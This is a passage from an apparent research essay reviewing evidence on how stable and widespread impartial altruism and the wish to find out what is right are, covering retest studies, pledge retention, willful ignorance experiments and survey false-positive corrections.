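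Selection is a problem even if people's traits don't change. The effective altruists studied were people who like the movement, read its forums and were willing to fill in a long survey. A nurse who gives a fifth of her salary to malaria charities but has never heard of the movement would not have been included. Hospitals also screen kidney donors extensively before surgery. If they turn away volunteers who seem impulsive or callous, the remaining donors will look unusually free of those traits, even if the volunteers as a group were not.

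A study of donors also can't show how many other people resemble them. On the task of choosing money for others, the donors averaged 1.24 standard deviations above the controls. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, 11% of controls were at least as generous as the average donor. That is 110,000 people per million, while at most about 100 per million will ever give a kidney to a stranger. Even if all 100 scored that high, fewer than one in a thousand people with such scores would donate, so a high score is nearly useless for predicting who will become a donor.

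The same method gives a smaller share for the effective altruists' profile. About 17% of controls would match or exceed their average on expansive altruism, and 14% on effectiveness-focus. If the two scores correlate at 0.23, as they did among American online workers, about 4% would match or exceed both averages. These could be people who would act like effective altruists if they knew of the movement, or people who readily agree with high-minded statements. Researchers could check what else the high-scoring controls said and did, but only about seven of the 176 would fit the profile. The researchers also recruited these controls to resemble effective altruists and organ donors in age, gender and nationality, not to represent any country's population.

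## Checking whether the disposition lasts

Law and colleagues surveyed each effective altruist and kidney donor only once, as did most of the researchers whose figures appear above. A person who passes every test today may give different answers next week without having changed, so researchers need to repeat the tests. They also need donation records to find out whether people keep their opinions but stop giving, experiments to find out whether arguments change people's minds, and long-running surveys to find out whether a whole country becomes more or less generous over the decades.

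### The same questions a week later

Psychologists have retested answers to moral dilemmas more directly than most moral attitudes. *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer and colleagues, 2017) asked 122 adults about dilemmas like the runaway trolley twice, at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found the same correlation among 288 people, nearly all of them British. For each of six scenarios, they rated twice, from 1 to 7, whether someone should cause one death to save five people.

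Even with a correlation of 0.66, 49% of the ratings changed within about a week, by two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict. More than half of the participants reversed their verdict on at least one scenario.

Few of the people who changed their answers seem to have been persuaded of anything. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested 241 of the participants a third time, people who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said they had changed their minds after thinking about the scenarios or discussing them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the instability is probably measurement error, and people's judgments might be more stable if they faced such a choice in real life.

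Even perfectly stable answers to moral dilemmas would be little evidence that someone's impartial concern for strangers lasts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on these dilemmas, combines six studies that measured how far people's answers depend on whether an action does more good than harm. This sensitivity to consequences had a correlation of −0.07 with impartial beneficence, which is indistinguishable from zero.

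The universalism task measures something closer to the trait, but its retest correlation for real-money choices was even lower, at 0.45. Questionnaires about general moral values have somewhat higher retest correlations. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much people value things like loyalty and preventing harm. Correlations for its five parts ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in the other.

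Moral conviction may help an attitude last. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) found across five longitudinal studies and 19 topics that attitudes changed less when people held them on moral grounds. So someone who thinks it would be wrong not to help distant strangers may be more likely to keep that attitude than someone who merely likes the idea of helping.

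### Why top scorers slip

Any score reflects a person's attitude plus some luck, such as a good mood or a generous reading of one statement. People who score above a very high cutoff are more likely than others to have had luck that raised their score, and they probably won't have the same luck next time. As a group, they will score lower when retested, even if nobody's attitude has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

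Take the American online workers' scores for expansive altruism, with their average of 4.4 and standard deviation of 1.1, and suppose that they have a retest correlation of 0.66. The best prediction of somebody's second score is then

second score = 4.4 + 0.66 × (first score − 4.4).

Someone who scores 6 on the first test can expect to score about 5.5 on the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, 73 of every 1,000 people will score at least 6 on the first test, and those 73 will average 6.5 on the first test and 5.8 on the second.

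| | 6 or more on second test | Below 6 on second test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more on first test | 29 | 44 |
| Below 6 on first test | 44 | 883 |

The share above the cutoff is 7.3% both times, but only 40% of the people who pass the first test also pass the second. A researcher who retested only the 73 people who passed the first test might conclude that most of them had lost their altruism, and would miss the 44 people who passed only the second.

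Luck also inflates the count. If everybody took the test many times and the researcher averaged their scores, only about 37 people in 1,000 would reach 6, half as many as on a single test. With a cutoff of 5, the count would fall by only about 15%, from 293 to about 250.

The same correction lowers the predicted share of people who score high on both expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. At a cutoff of 6 on both, the bell-curve prediction falls from about 1% to 0.5%. At a cutoff of 5, it falls only from 11% to 10%, because removing the luck also reveals a stronger link between the two traits. These corrections assume that luck on one scale is unrelated to luck on the other. The corrected shares would still be too high if the same people agreed with everything on both scales each time, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent habit.

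### Keeping a pledge

People may pledge a tenth of their income at a moment of unusual enthusiasm, so some would probably become less altruistic later even if pledging were a perfect sign of altruism at the time. Giving What We Can's early estimate was that roughly 5% of pledgers were lost each year. At that rate, of 1,000 pledgers, 774 would remain after five years and 599 after ten.

Later records look worse at first and then much steadier. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to the share of pledgers who record any donation with the organisation in a given year:

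*P*(*t*) = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52<sup>*t*</sup>

Here *t* is the number of years since the pledge, starting at 0, and *P* is a percentage. The curve has a floor of 27.8%, and the part above the floor shrinks by 48% every year.

| Years since pledging | Still giving, if 5% stop each year | Recording a donation, on Whitfield's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 59% |
| 1 | 95% | 44% |
| 2 | 90% | 36% |
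| 3 | 86% | 32% |
| 5 | 77% | 29% |
| 10 | 60% | 28% |

A single annual rate of decline can mislead in either direction. The share of pledgers recording donations falls by about a quarter between the first year and the second. If it kept falling that fast, only 3% would be recording donations after ten years, instead of 28%. A core of committed donors seems to remain after the early losses. In recent cohorts, pledgers who record donations give about the same amount each year, roughly $8,500 on average. But Whitfield's data go back only about ten years, so nobody knows whether the committed donors will keep giving until they retire.

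Pledgers don't have to record their donations, and many who record nothing may still give. About 65% of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded no donations in 2023. Giving What We Can surveyed a sample of them. Only 48 people, about 10%, replied, and 28 of them said they had donated. The organisation then followed up with 50 people who hadn't answered the first survey. Six of them reported how much they had given to highly effective charities in 2023, and all six reported zero. Two more said they had donated but gave no amount.

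About 73% of pledgers would have given in 2023 if everyone who recorded nothing were like the 48, and about 40% if the people who ignored the survey gave nothing. Whitfield thinks the second assumption is much closer to the truth, because people who had kept giving would have had more reason to answer.

Even 40% could overstate how many kept the pledge, since a $20 donation counts as giving. Some pledgers also recorded a regular donation and may have stopped paying without cancelling the record. But a year without donations doesn't prove that somebody has stopped caring. Most people who answered the follow-up said they had no income to spare or intended to give later.

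Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated, while those who stay give more over time. People who first took a temporary pledge were much more likely than other pledgers to keep a lifetime one. The temporary pledge may build a habit of giving, or it may filter out people whose enthusiasm was brief. If it mainly filters, an estimate of the number of lasting altruists should include only people who have given for a few years.

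### Leaving the movement

Estimates of how many people leave the effective altruism movement vary even more than the pledge figures. In *More empirical data on value drift*, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours counts people as having dropped out if they stop both engaging with the community and working on paths it considers high-impact. He reviewed several groups, most of them small. The two groups of donors come from *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, which classified people its author knew by how much they gave or the equivalent effort they made.

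| Group | What counts as a loss | Lost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 staff at a 2014 retreat | Dropping out | 0% | 6 years |
| 24 speakers at the retreat | Dropping out | 4% | 6 years |
| All 69 people at the retreat | Dropping out | 14% | 6 years |
| About 1,500 people who took a survey in 2014 | No longer appearing in the survey | 40% | 4 years |
| 16 people giving about 50% | No longer giving about 50% | 44% | 5 years |
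| 22 people giving about 10% | No longer giving about 10% | 64% | 5 years |

Much of the variation comes from what counts as a loss. Seven of the 16 people who gave about half of their income stopped giving that much, but around five of the seven still gave about a tenth. Those five or so would pass almost any test except one of extreme sacrifice. Chance also contributes, since the 95% confidence interval for one speaker out of 24 (4%) runs from nearly 0% to 21%.

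The survey estimate compares totals from two years rather than following individuals. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined the movement by 2014, about 60% of the number who had taken the survey in 2014. A committed member who had stopped taking surveys would count as lost. However, people who joined before 2014 and skipped that year's survey but took the 2018 one could offset those who had left.

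Todd guessed that about 10% of the most engaged and socially connected members would become less involved over five years, compared with 40% of pledgers who had little other contact with the movement. He assumed that the movement would continue roughly as it was, and warned that it had not yet been through a major scandal. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's best-known donors, collapsed two years later. Loss rates from before 2020 may therefore understate later losses.

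Leaving a movement is also weak evidence that someone has lost the values that led them to join. *Retention in EA—Part I* draws on conversations with about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups, who mentioned burnout, conflict, moving house, having children and being unable to contribute as reasons for leaving. A man who stops going to meetings when his daughter is born, for example, can still hold the same values and keep up his monthly donation to a malaria charity.

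Staying in the movement can be just as misleading a sign as leaving it. Todd thinks people probably stay mainly because of their friends and colleagues in the movement. Leaving would badly disrupt the social life of somebody who works at an effective altruism organisation and lives with other effective altruists, so the 0% loss among staff is weak evidence that their altruism would last elsewhere.

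### Arguments and teaching

If moral attitudes respond to good arguments, a count taken today would miss people who would pass after hearing one. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Singer's drowning child argument in *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*. They added an evolutionary explanation of why we care less about distant victims, meant to make people distrust that feeling. The argument increased donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of a single needy child. Combining the two did not work significantly better than using one.

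This is encouraging for philosophers, but the participants made their donation decisions in the same session. Someone who gives a few dollars minutes after reading Singer's argument may never think about it again. The comparison with the picture is another reason for caution, since nobody would conclude that looking at a photograph had made someone impartial.

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) measured what students did outside the classroom. The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read an article and could watch a video, then joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

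The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the other group it stayed at 52%. A single class therefore changed opinion by 14 percentage points and meat purchases by seven, although a separate test with food vouchers found no detectable effect. Most students neither changed their opinion nor gave up meat.

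In another experiment, by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, students who heard a talk on meat, climate change and health reduced their meat purchases by five or six percentage points for three years, which is much longer than most experiments on persuasion last. This shows that teaching can have lasting effects on behaviour, but not that it creates altruists, because the students may have eaten less meat for the sake of their own health.

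Years of studying moral philosophy don't reliably change conduct either. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists, 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields. Ethicists may have started out different from their colleagues, so the survey doesn't test whether teaching ethics changes behavior. It does show that people can be persuaded by an argument and teach it for a living without much changing what they eat.

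More reflection doesn't always push people towards doing the most good. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, which found that thinking about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas made participants more sensitive to moral rules. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so a prompt to consider the number of people helped might have had a different effect.

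### Whole populations over time

A share estimated in 2026 would soon be out of date if generosity were changing quickly. The American evidence shows no steady trend. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan et al., 2022) combined 511 studies from 1956 to 2017 in which strangers could give up some personal benefit to cooperate, and found that cooperation rose slightly. Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing (2011) found that empathy scores among American college students fell between 1979 and 2009, but a later update found that empathy among young Americans had been rising again since about 2008.

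A researcher could report a moral decline or a recovery by choosing which decades to compare. Donations have fallen as a share of Americans' disposable income, but that share also depends on taxes, religion and how many households can afford to give. None of these series measures impartiality or scope sensitivity, so they can't show whether the share of people with both traits has changed.

### Age and danger

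Older people tend to be more generous but less impartial. *Older Adults Across the Globe Exhibit Increased Prosocial Behavior but Also Greater In-Group Preferences* (Cutler, Nitschke and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 46,576 people in 67 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Older respondents would give more of an imaginary sum to charity, but they favoured national charities over international ones more than younger people did. The global universalism survey found a small age gap in the same direction.

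Both surveys compare people of different ages at one point in time. A 70-year-old may differ from a 30-year-old because she has aged or because she grew up in the 1960s. If aging causes the difference, a young altruist may become a more generous donor and still no longer count as an impartial altruist, because more of her money goes to people nearby.

Danger may have a similar effect. Grimalda, Buchan and colleagues (2021) let Americans and Italians keep a bonus or give some of it to COVID-19 relief. People with personal exposure to the disease gave more, but participants gave about twice as much to relief in their own area as to national or global relief. The number of cases nearby made no difference. Because personal exposure wasn't random, exposed participants may also have differed in other ways.

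Stress may also make people more cautious about acting for the greater good. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which Chinese students under acute stress became more sensitive to moral rules and more inclined to do nothing in dilemmas. The dilemmas didn't involve giving, so the students may have been just as generous as before.

### Wealth and power

A widely cited set of experiments suggested that wealth makes people selfish. Piff, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Having Less, Giving More*, found that people of lower social class gave more to strangers and were more helpful. Stamos and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered replications of the finding about giving and found no such relationship. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) had already found mostly the opposite in large representative surveys. People of higher social class were more likely to donate and gave a larger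 percentage of their income.

Rich and poor people differ in many ways besides money, so neither result shows how becoming rich would affect a particular person. Fisman and colleagues found that Americans became more self-interested after their household income rose. This is more direct evidence, but ordinary pay rises are much smaller than a fortune.

The billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, promise to give away at least half of their wealth. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old* (2025) reports an analysis by the Institute for Policy Studies, which found that their giving falls far short of this and that many of the 256 signatories are richer than ever. Some may be waiting, since the pledge allows them to leave the money in their wills. But those who wait have sacrificed little so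 far, and an observer can't yet distinguish them from signatories who will change their minds.

The effect of power has a clearer experimental test. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders, who decided how to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total earnings. In an experiment with 478 people, they did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from.

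In a second experiment, with 240 people, the researchers measured the leaders' honesty beforehand and then watched them over several rounds. More honest people started out behaving better, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Honesty-humility is also the trait that most consistently set the strongest altruists apart in Rhoads and colleagues' study. If the result carries over to larger stakes, a person who passes every test of altruism while she has little power could fail some of them once she has a lot.

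## Measuring the wish to find out what is right

A person could gain power, stay just as generous and still spend a fortune on the wrong things. The tests described so far measure how much people will do for others, and for whom, given what they already believe is good, but not whether they want to know if those beliefs are mistaken. A sixteenth-century missionary who gave up his home and his health to save the souls of strangers was an altruist by almost any standard, but he may not have wanted to hear that the strangers needed something else.

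### Two donors with the same cause

Philosophers distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Someone who wants to do good *de dicto* wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to do good *de re* wants particular things she believes are good, such as healthy children or less racism.

Suppose two women each give a tenth of their income to a charity that protects children from malaria. Both then become convinced that they should be helping caged hens instead. One moves her donations to the hens, because she had supported the children only as the best cause she knew of. The other agrees that the hens matter more but keeps giving to the children, because they are what she cares about. Before they changed their minds, their donations and questionnaire scores could have been identical.

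Both women would switch charities if they learned that the malaria charity's nets tear within a week, since that is a fact about how to protect children. *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* (Strandberg 2007) makes this point with a woman who refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. She starts giving when she learns that they won't, but she wanted to help people in need all along. To find out whether she wants the good de dicto, we would have to change her mind about what makes an action right, not only about what beggars buy.

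Even that may not be enough. Strandberg adds that people who change their moral views often already have some desire that fits the new view. If the first woman had always been fond of hens, her switch would prove little. The most informative test uses a cause that the donor doesn't currently care about. The effectiveness-focus scale doesn't test this, because people can follow the evidence to the most effective way of reaching a goal they never question.

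### Is it a fetish?

The philosopher Michael Smith thinks there is something wrong with people whose basic motive is to do whatever is right. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he points out that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motives reliably change too. Externalists hold that a moral judgement can't motivate anyone without a separate desire. Smith argues that they can explain the change only by crediting her with an underlying desire to do what is right, whatever it is. He objects that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, and says that caring about these things only because they are right would make a fetish of morality.

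In *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, Bosco (2025) illustrates the objection with Bernard Williams's example of a man who saves his wife. If the man has to remind himself that saving her is right, he has had "one thought too many". Bosco replies that the same motive doesn't usually seem strange outside morality. A man who wants to eat whatever is healthy, and changes his breakfast when the advice changes, isn't making a fetish of health. She also discusses James Dreier's suggestion that a good person may want to *want* what is right. Such a person would come to care about the hens themselves, not just about doing her duty to them.

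Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, defends the de dicto motive more directly, arguing that good people sometimes re-examine even their most basic moral beliefs and that this shows they have the motive alongside more concrete concerns. Someone who cares only about equality has no reason to ask whether equality is worth caring about, since the answer could only hinder their pursuit of it. In a later paper, *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, Aboodi accepts that the motive is sometimes less virtuous than the alternative, for example when love for one's spouse should be enough, so Smith may be right about the husband but wrong about the donor.

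An estimator doesn't have to decide who is more admirable. Smith expects a good donor to switch when her moral judgement changes, and disagrees with externalists about why. But he is describing what happens after she changes her mind. Surveys could separately measure how many people would look for reasons to change theirs.

### A suspicion about most people

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a future in which AI advisers let people reflect on ethics far more deeply than anyone can today. They suspect that very few people would want to, and that the most common attitude among people now would be that such reflection is confusing or senseless, that it wouldn't change their views, or that it would turn them into someone undesirably alien.

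Some people might agree to reflect only if certain beliefs were off limits, such as a religious doctrine or the overriding importance of nature. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to politicians, who choose advisers to help carry out their worldview, not to tell them that it is wrong. Other people might decline to act on the conclusions they would reach. Someone buying a birthday present for his partner may suspect that after countless years of thought he would see no reason to put his partner's interests ahead of a stranger's, but he will probably still buy the present.

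Moorhouse and MacAskill present this as a suspicion and cite no survey, though they observe that people don't generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality. The number of exceptions matters to their wider argument because they think a minority who want the good de dicto (whatever the good turns out to be) could trade with everyone else.

### Wanting to be a better person

People who want to find out what is right would presumably like to be better people, so research on how people want to change is one source of evidence. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to answer the same questions about them. Both groups were less interested in changing the participants' honesty, compassion and fairness than in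 changing traits like anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This remained true after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for how much of each trait the participants already had.

The gap was wide when participants had to set priorities. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that in one of the two samples, 48% of participants put becoming less anxious among their top three goals, and 44% put becoming less depressed. Only 9% chose becoming more compassionate, and 3% chose becoming more moral in general.

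In three follow-up studies of 856 people in total, Sun and Berman's *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement* found that people most want to improve the traits that they expect to make them happier and help them reach their goals. London Business School's *What's in it for me?* adds that participants didn't expect becoming more moral to make them worse off, but they expected other improvements to benefit them more. They also thought they were already highly moral, and Berman suggests that admitting otherwise "requires a life reevaluation". In a review of research on how people see their own morality, Leach and Iyer likewise argue that the wish to think well of oneself can outweigh the wish to improve. This fits the part of the conjecture about people who assume that reflection wouldn't change their views.

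But people can give a trait low priority and still want more of it. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 strengths of character, including kindness. On average, people wanted more of all 24. A strength's link with well-being predicted how much they wanted to increase it, but its moral value did not. The German speakers, unlike the English speakers, had signed up for a programme to increase their well-being, so they may have been unusually keen on self-improvement.

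None of these figures is a good estimate of how many people want the good de dicto. Someone who wants to be more compassionate already assumes that compassion is good. Even the 3% who wanted to be more moral in general may have meant living up to standards they had no intention of questioning. On the other hand, someone who badly wants to know what is right may still give priority to easing their depression. A wish to be more open-minded would be better evidence. *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes research in which 952 people answered questions about how they could become morally better. Open-mindedness came up, but less often than compassion.

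### Is there anything to find out?

People may see little point in looking for moral truth if they don't think there is any. In a 2008 study described in Pölzler and Wright's *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people whether each of a set of statements was true, false, or an opinion or attitude. One statement was that it is good to donate a significant proportion of one's income anonymously. Goodwin and Darley concluded that people see their core ethical beliefs as largely objective. Later results were more mixed. According to the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), some people in some circumstances gave objectivist answers, while others gave relativist ones.

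Goodwin and Darley also asked participants what they would conclude if somebody disagreed with them. According to a review by Pölzler and Wright, the answer "The other person is surely mistaken" counted as objectivism, while "It could be that you are mistaken, and the other person is correct" counted as subjectivism. This scoring is nearly backwards for finding truth-seekers. Someone who admits she could be mistaken seems to think there is something to be mistaken about, and she has more reason to investigate than someone who is sure of the answer.

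Pölzler and Wright tried to fix this and other problems in a new experiment. They recruited 172 Americans, about half of them students, and kept the 117 who passed checks on attention and understanding. In one task, they asked participants which metaphor best describes moral facts.

| Moral facts are | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Cultural inventions | 53% |
| Individual inventions | 19% |
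| Discovered, like other facts about the objective world | 13% |
| Divine commandments | 11% |
| Illusions | 4% |

Across all abstract tasks of this kind, 77% of answers denied that there are objective moral truths. So did 89% of answers about concrete issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Half of the participants consistently denied such truths, and nobody consistently affirmed them.

These figures may be too high. Most of the tasks offered four answers that denied objective truth and two that affirmed it, so someone choosing at random would deny it 67% of the time. In the task that asked people to pick a theory of morality, 68% of answers denied it. Participants had to explain some of their choices in writing, so few can have been choosing at random throughout, but people who weren't sure what they thought could still have favored anti-objectivist answers because there were more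 of them. When Pölzler and Wright rescored the concrete disagreement task the way earlier researchers had, the share of objectivist answers also rose from 11% to 40%.

The 13% who think we discover moral facts have the most obvious reason to look for them, but they are only about 15 people, and some may think they have already found them. The 11% who see morality as divine commandments may search just as earnestly, but perhaps only within their own faith, the kind of limited reflection Moorhouse and MacAskill describe.

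The other 76% may still see a point in moral reflection. Someone who thinks morality is a human invention can still suspect her values are confused, and want to act on the ones she would have after thinking longer. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a view of this sort, on which the right action is the one an idealised version of oneself would prefer. So disbelief in objective truth only weakly supports their conjecture. To test it, a researcher would have to ask the same people whether they want to reflect.

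### Choosing not to know

If people wanted to do what is right, whatever it cost them, they would at least accept free information about whom their choices hurt. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in 2007 with a simple game, which Grossman and Hua (2025) describe in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. It works like this:

1. A participant chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5.
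2. Her choice also determines whether another person gets $1 or $5, but she doesn't know which option is better for that person.
3. She can find out by clicking a button, which costs nothing.
4. She chooses A or B, whether or not she has clicked.

Suppose each option is equally likely to be the better one for the other person. If the participant takes A without looking, the two people get $9 between them on average. If she looks and then picks the option with the larger total, they get $10.50 on average. Looking costs her an average of 50 cents, because she gives up a dollar half the time, but it gains the other person an average of $2, so anyone who gives both people equal weight should look.

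In the original experiment, 44% of participants didn't click. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies that used the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant. Rates in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. A broader meta-analysis, Vu and colleagues' *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), put the share at 40%. It also found that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

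Grossman and Hua note that inattention, rather than avoidance, may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance. In one experiment, the rate of ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose between knowing and not knowing, and it was lower still when the information appeared unless they declined it. A few people seem to avoid seeing the payoffs so that they won't be tempted by them. But many participants appear to be keeping themselves an excuse, because people who ignore the button when the truth might oblige them to pay are more willing to click it when the truth won't.

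The button reveals how much money each person gets, a much smaller matter than what is right. A participant who avoids it probably already believes that she shouldn't take $4 from somebody to gain $1, and would rather not learn that she is doing so. Moral reflection could convince her that she should make larger sacrifices, such as giving away a tenth of her income or giving up meat. On the other hand, reading about ethics can be enjoyable, and nothing forces a reader to act on it. We can't safely assume that the 55% or so who click would also want their basic values examined.

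Evidence on real moral issues is less clear. Grossman and Hua cite research on whether people who eat meat avoid information about its harms. The results were mixed and depended on the details of the experiment.

### Generous and certain, partial and curious

Giving What We Can pledgers were more willing than other people to change their minds, which is the best evidence that altruism and open-mindedness go together. Effective altruists also enjoyed effortful thinking more than Law and colleagues' controls did, but organ donors did not clearly enjoy it more. This contrast suggests that intellectual curiosity may be typical of effective altruism and not of strong altruists in general, though enjoying thought isn't the same as being open to correction. Effective altruists pride themselves on switching causes, so the movement may attract open-minded people, or teach its members to describe themselves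 that way.

Even if the two traits are correlated, many people could have one without the other. A man might give half his salary to prevent blindness in poor countries, treat strangers alike, check how many people each charity helps, and pass every test in the hypothetical town from the first section. He might also be certain he has found the right cause and throw away letters from people who disagree. People hold attitudes more firmly when they see them as moral, so the conviction that makes him a reliable donor may also make him hard to correct.

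Imagine a woman who gives only to charities in her home town. She would give a friend $800 of the economists' $1,000 and a stranger $200, and she has never thought much about animals. But she worries that she may be wrong about all this. She reads people who disagree with her, and she once gave up a well-paid job because an argument convinced her that the work was harmful. She fails nearly every test of impartiality, and every estimate in the previous sections would leave her out.

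A count of people who will pay for eye operations next year would include the man but not the woman. She may still be more likely than he is to use a vast fortune well after decades of good advice. That depends on where her reflection leads her, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people who start with different intuitions would all reach the same views. It also depends on whether she acts on her conclusions. Many of the ethics professors who thought it wrong to eat meat evidently ate it anyway.

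### A question to ask

None of the studies described here asks people whether they would want to act on the results of open-ended moral reflection. A survey could put it like this:

> Think of the cause you would most like to help. Suppose you knew that, after several years of thinking about right and wrong, with all the facts you wanted and advisers who disagreed with one another, you would be convinced that a different cause matters much more. You don't feel drawn to that cause today. If you had $1,000 to give away now, what would you do with it?

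Respondents would choose one of five answers:

- Give it all to the new cause.
- Give some to each.
- Give it all to my present cause.
- I would never come to believe that.
- The question makes no sense to me.

The last three answers correspond roughly to the attitudes that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to be most common: seeing one's reflective self as alien, expecting one's views not to move, and finding the idea senseless. A follow-up question could be whether any beliefs should be exempt from the reflection. A random half of the sample could answer a version of the original question in which they learn only that their favourite charity wastes its money. If most people switch in that version but few do in the original, they are open to correction about facts but not about values.

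People could still easily say yes to a question about reflection, with the same optimism that the New York students showed about donating a tenth of their income. Researchers could raise the stakes by letting each participant direct a real donation of $100. Participants would pick a charity, spend a month reading the best arguments for other causes, and then pick again. Before reading, they would have to decide which choice would count.

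Someone who wants the good de dicto has a reason to let the later choice count, because she will know more by then. Some people would refuse for a good reason, such as fear that the researchers had chosen the readings to manipulate them. Letting participants choose some of the readings, and asking those who refuse why, would help identify these people. With 1,000 participants, a share of 3% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%. The same people could also divide money between friends and strangers, and choose between helping ten people and helping a hundred. Researchers could then see how many of the truth-seekers are already impartial and scope-sensitive, and how many are more like the woman who gives only in her home town.

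## Turning the evidence into an estimate

Estimating the share of people who have all the traits means relying on studies that each measure only one or two. The estimate has to exclude people who passed a test by mistake, combine the traits, and adjust for differences between what people say and what they do. Most of the data come from the US, so the result applies at best to adults in rich countries.

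### Removing false positives

Suppose 1% of people have a trait, and 90% of them pass a test for it, but so do 5% of everyone else. In a population of 10,000, 90 of the 100 people who have the trait would pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 who don't. The reported share would be 5.9%, almost six times the true share, and only 15% of those who passed would have the trait.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for rare diseases. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction:

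*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *p* is the true share, *q* is the share of all people who pass the test, *s* is the share of genuine cases who pass, and *f* is the share of everyone else who pass. In the example, *p* = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the original 1%.

For a rare trait, the estimate depends almost entirely on *f*. If 3% of people pass and the test catches 90% of genuine cases, the true share is 2.2% when *f* is 1%, 1.1% when *f* is 2%, and zero when *f* is 3%. When *f* is 4%, the formula gives a negative number. Ausvet's online calculator flags negative results because they mean the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

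Error rates vary widely between samples. In 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in online survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes, although the true share rounds to zero. Among people who described themselves as Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of everyone else. Many of the scores for expansive altruism also come from people who signed up online to do paid tasks.

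More careful surveys still contain errors. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) discusses a large American health survey in which 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy (0.8%) reported a virgin pregnancy. An error rate that low hardly matters when measuring a trait that half the population has, but if only 0.2% have the trait, false reports would outnumber true ones.

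Asking a survey question twice helps catch mistaken answers. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner re-examined a claim that some non-citizens vote in American elections. In a panel of about 19,000 people, 20 said they were citizens in 2010 but non-citizens in 2012, and three of those 20 had a record of voting in 2010. Of the 85 who said they were non-citizens both times, none had a record of voting. The apparent non-citizen voters were almost certainly citizens who had ticked the wrong box.

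If the mistakes in the first example were equally random, 77% of people who passed the test twice would be genuine, compared with 15% of those who passed once. But asking twice doesn't catch people who agree with everything out of habit. Screening people out can also increase error. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that matching respondents to voter files did this by removing valid respondents.

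### Combining the traits

To avoid assuming that the traits are independent, an estimator can start with the people who have two of them and ask what fraction of those people have the third:

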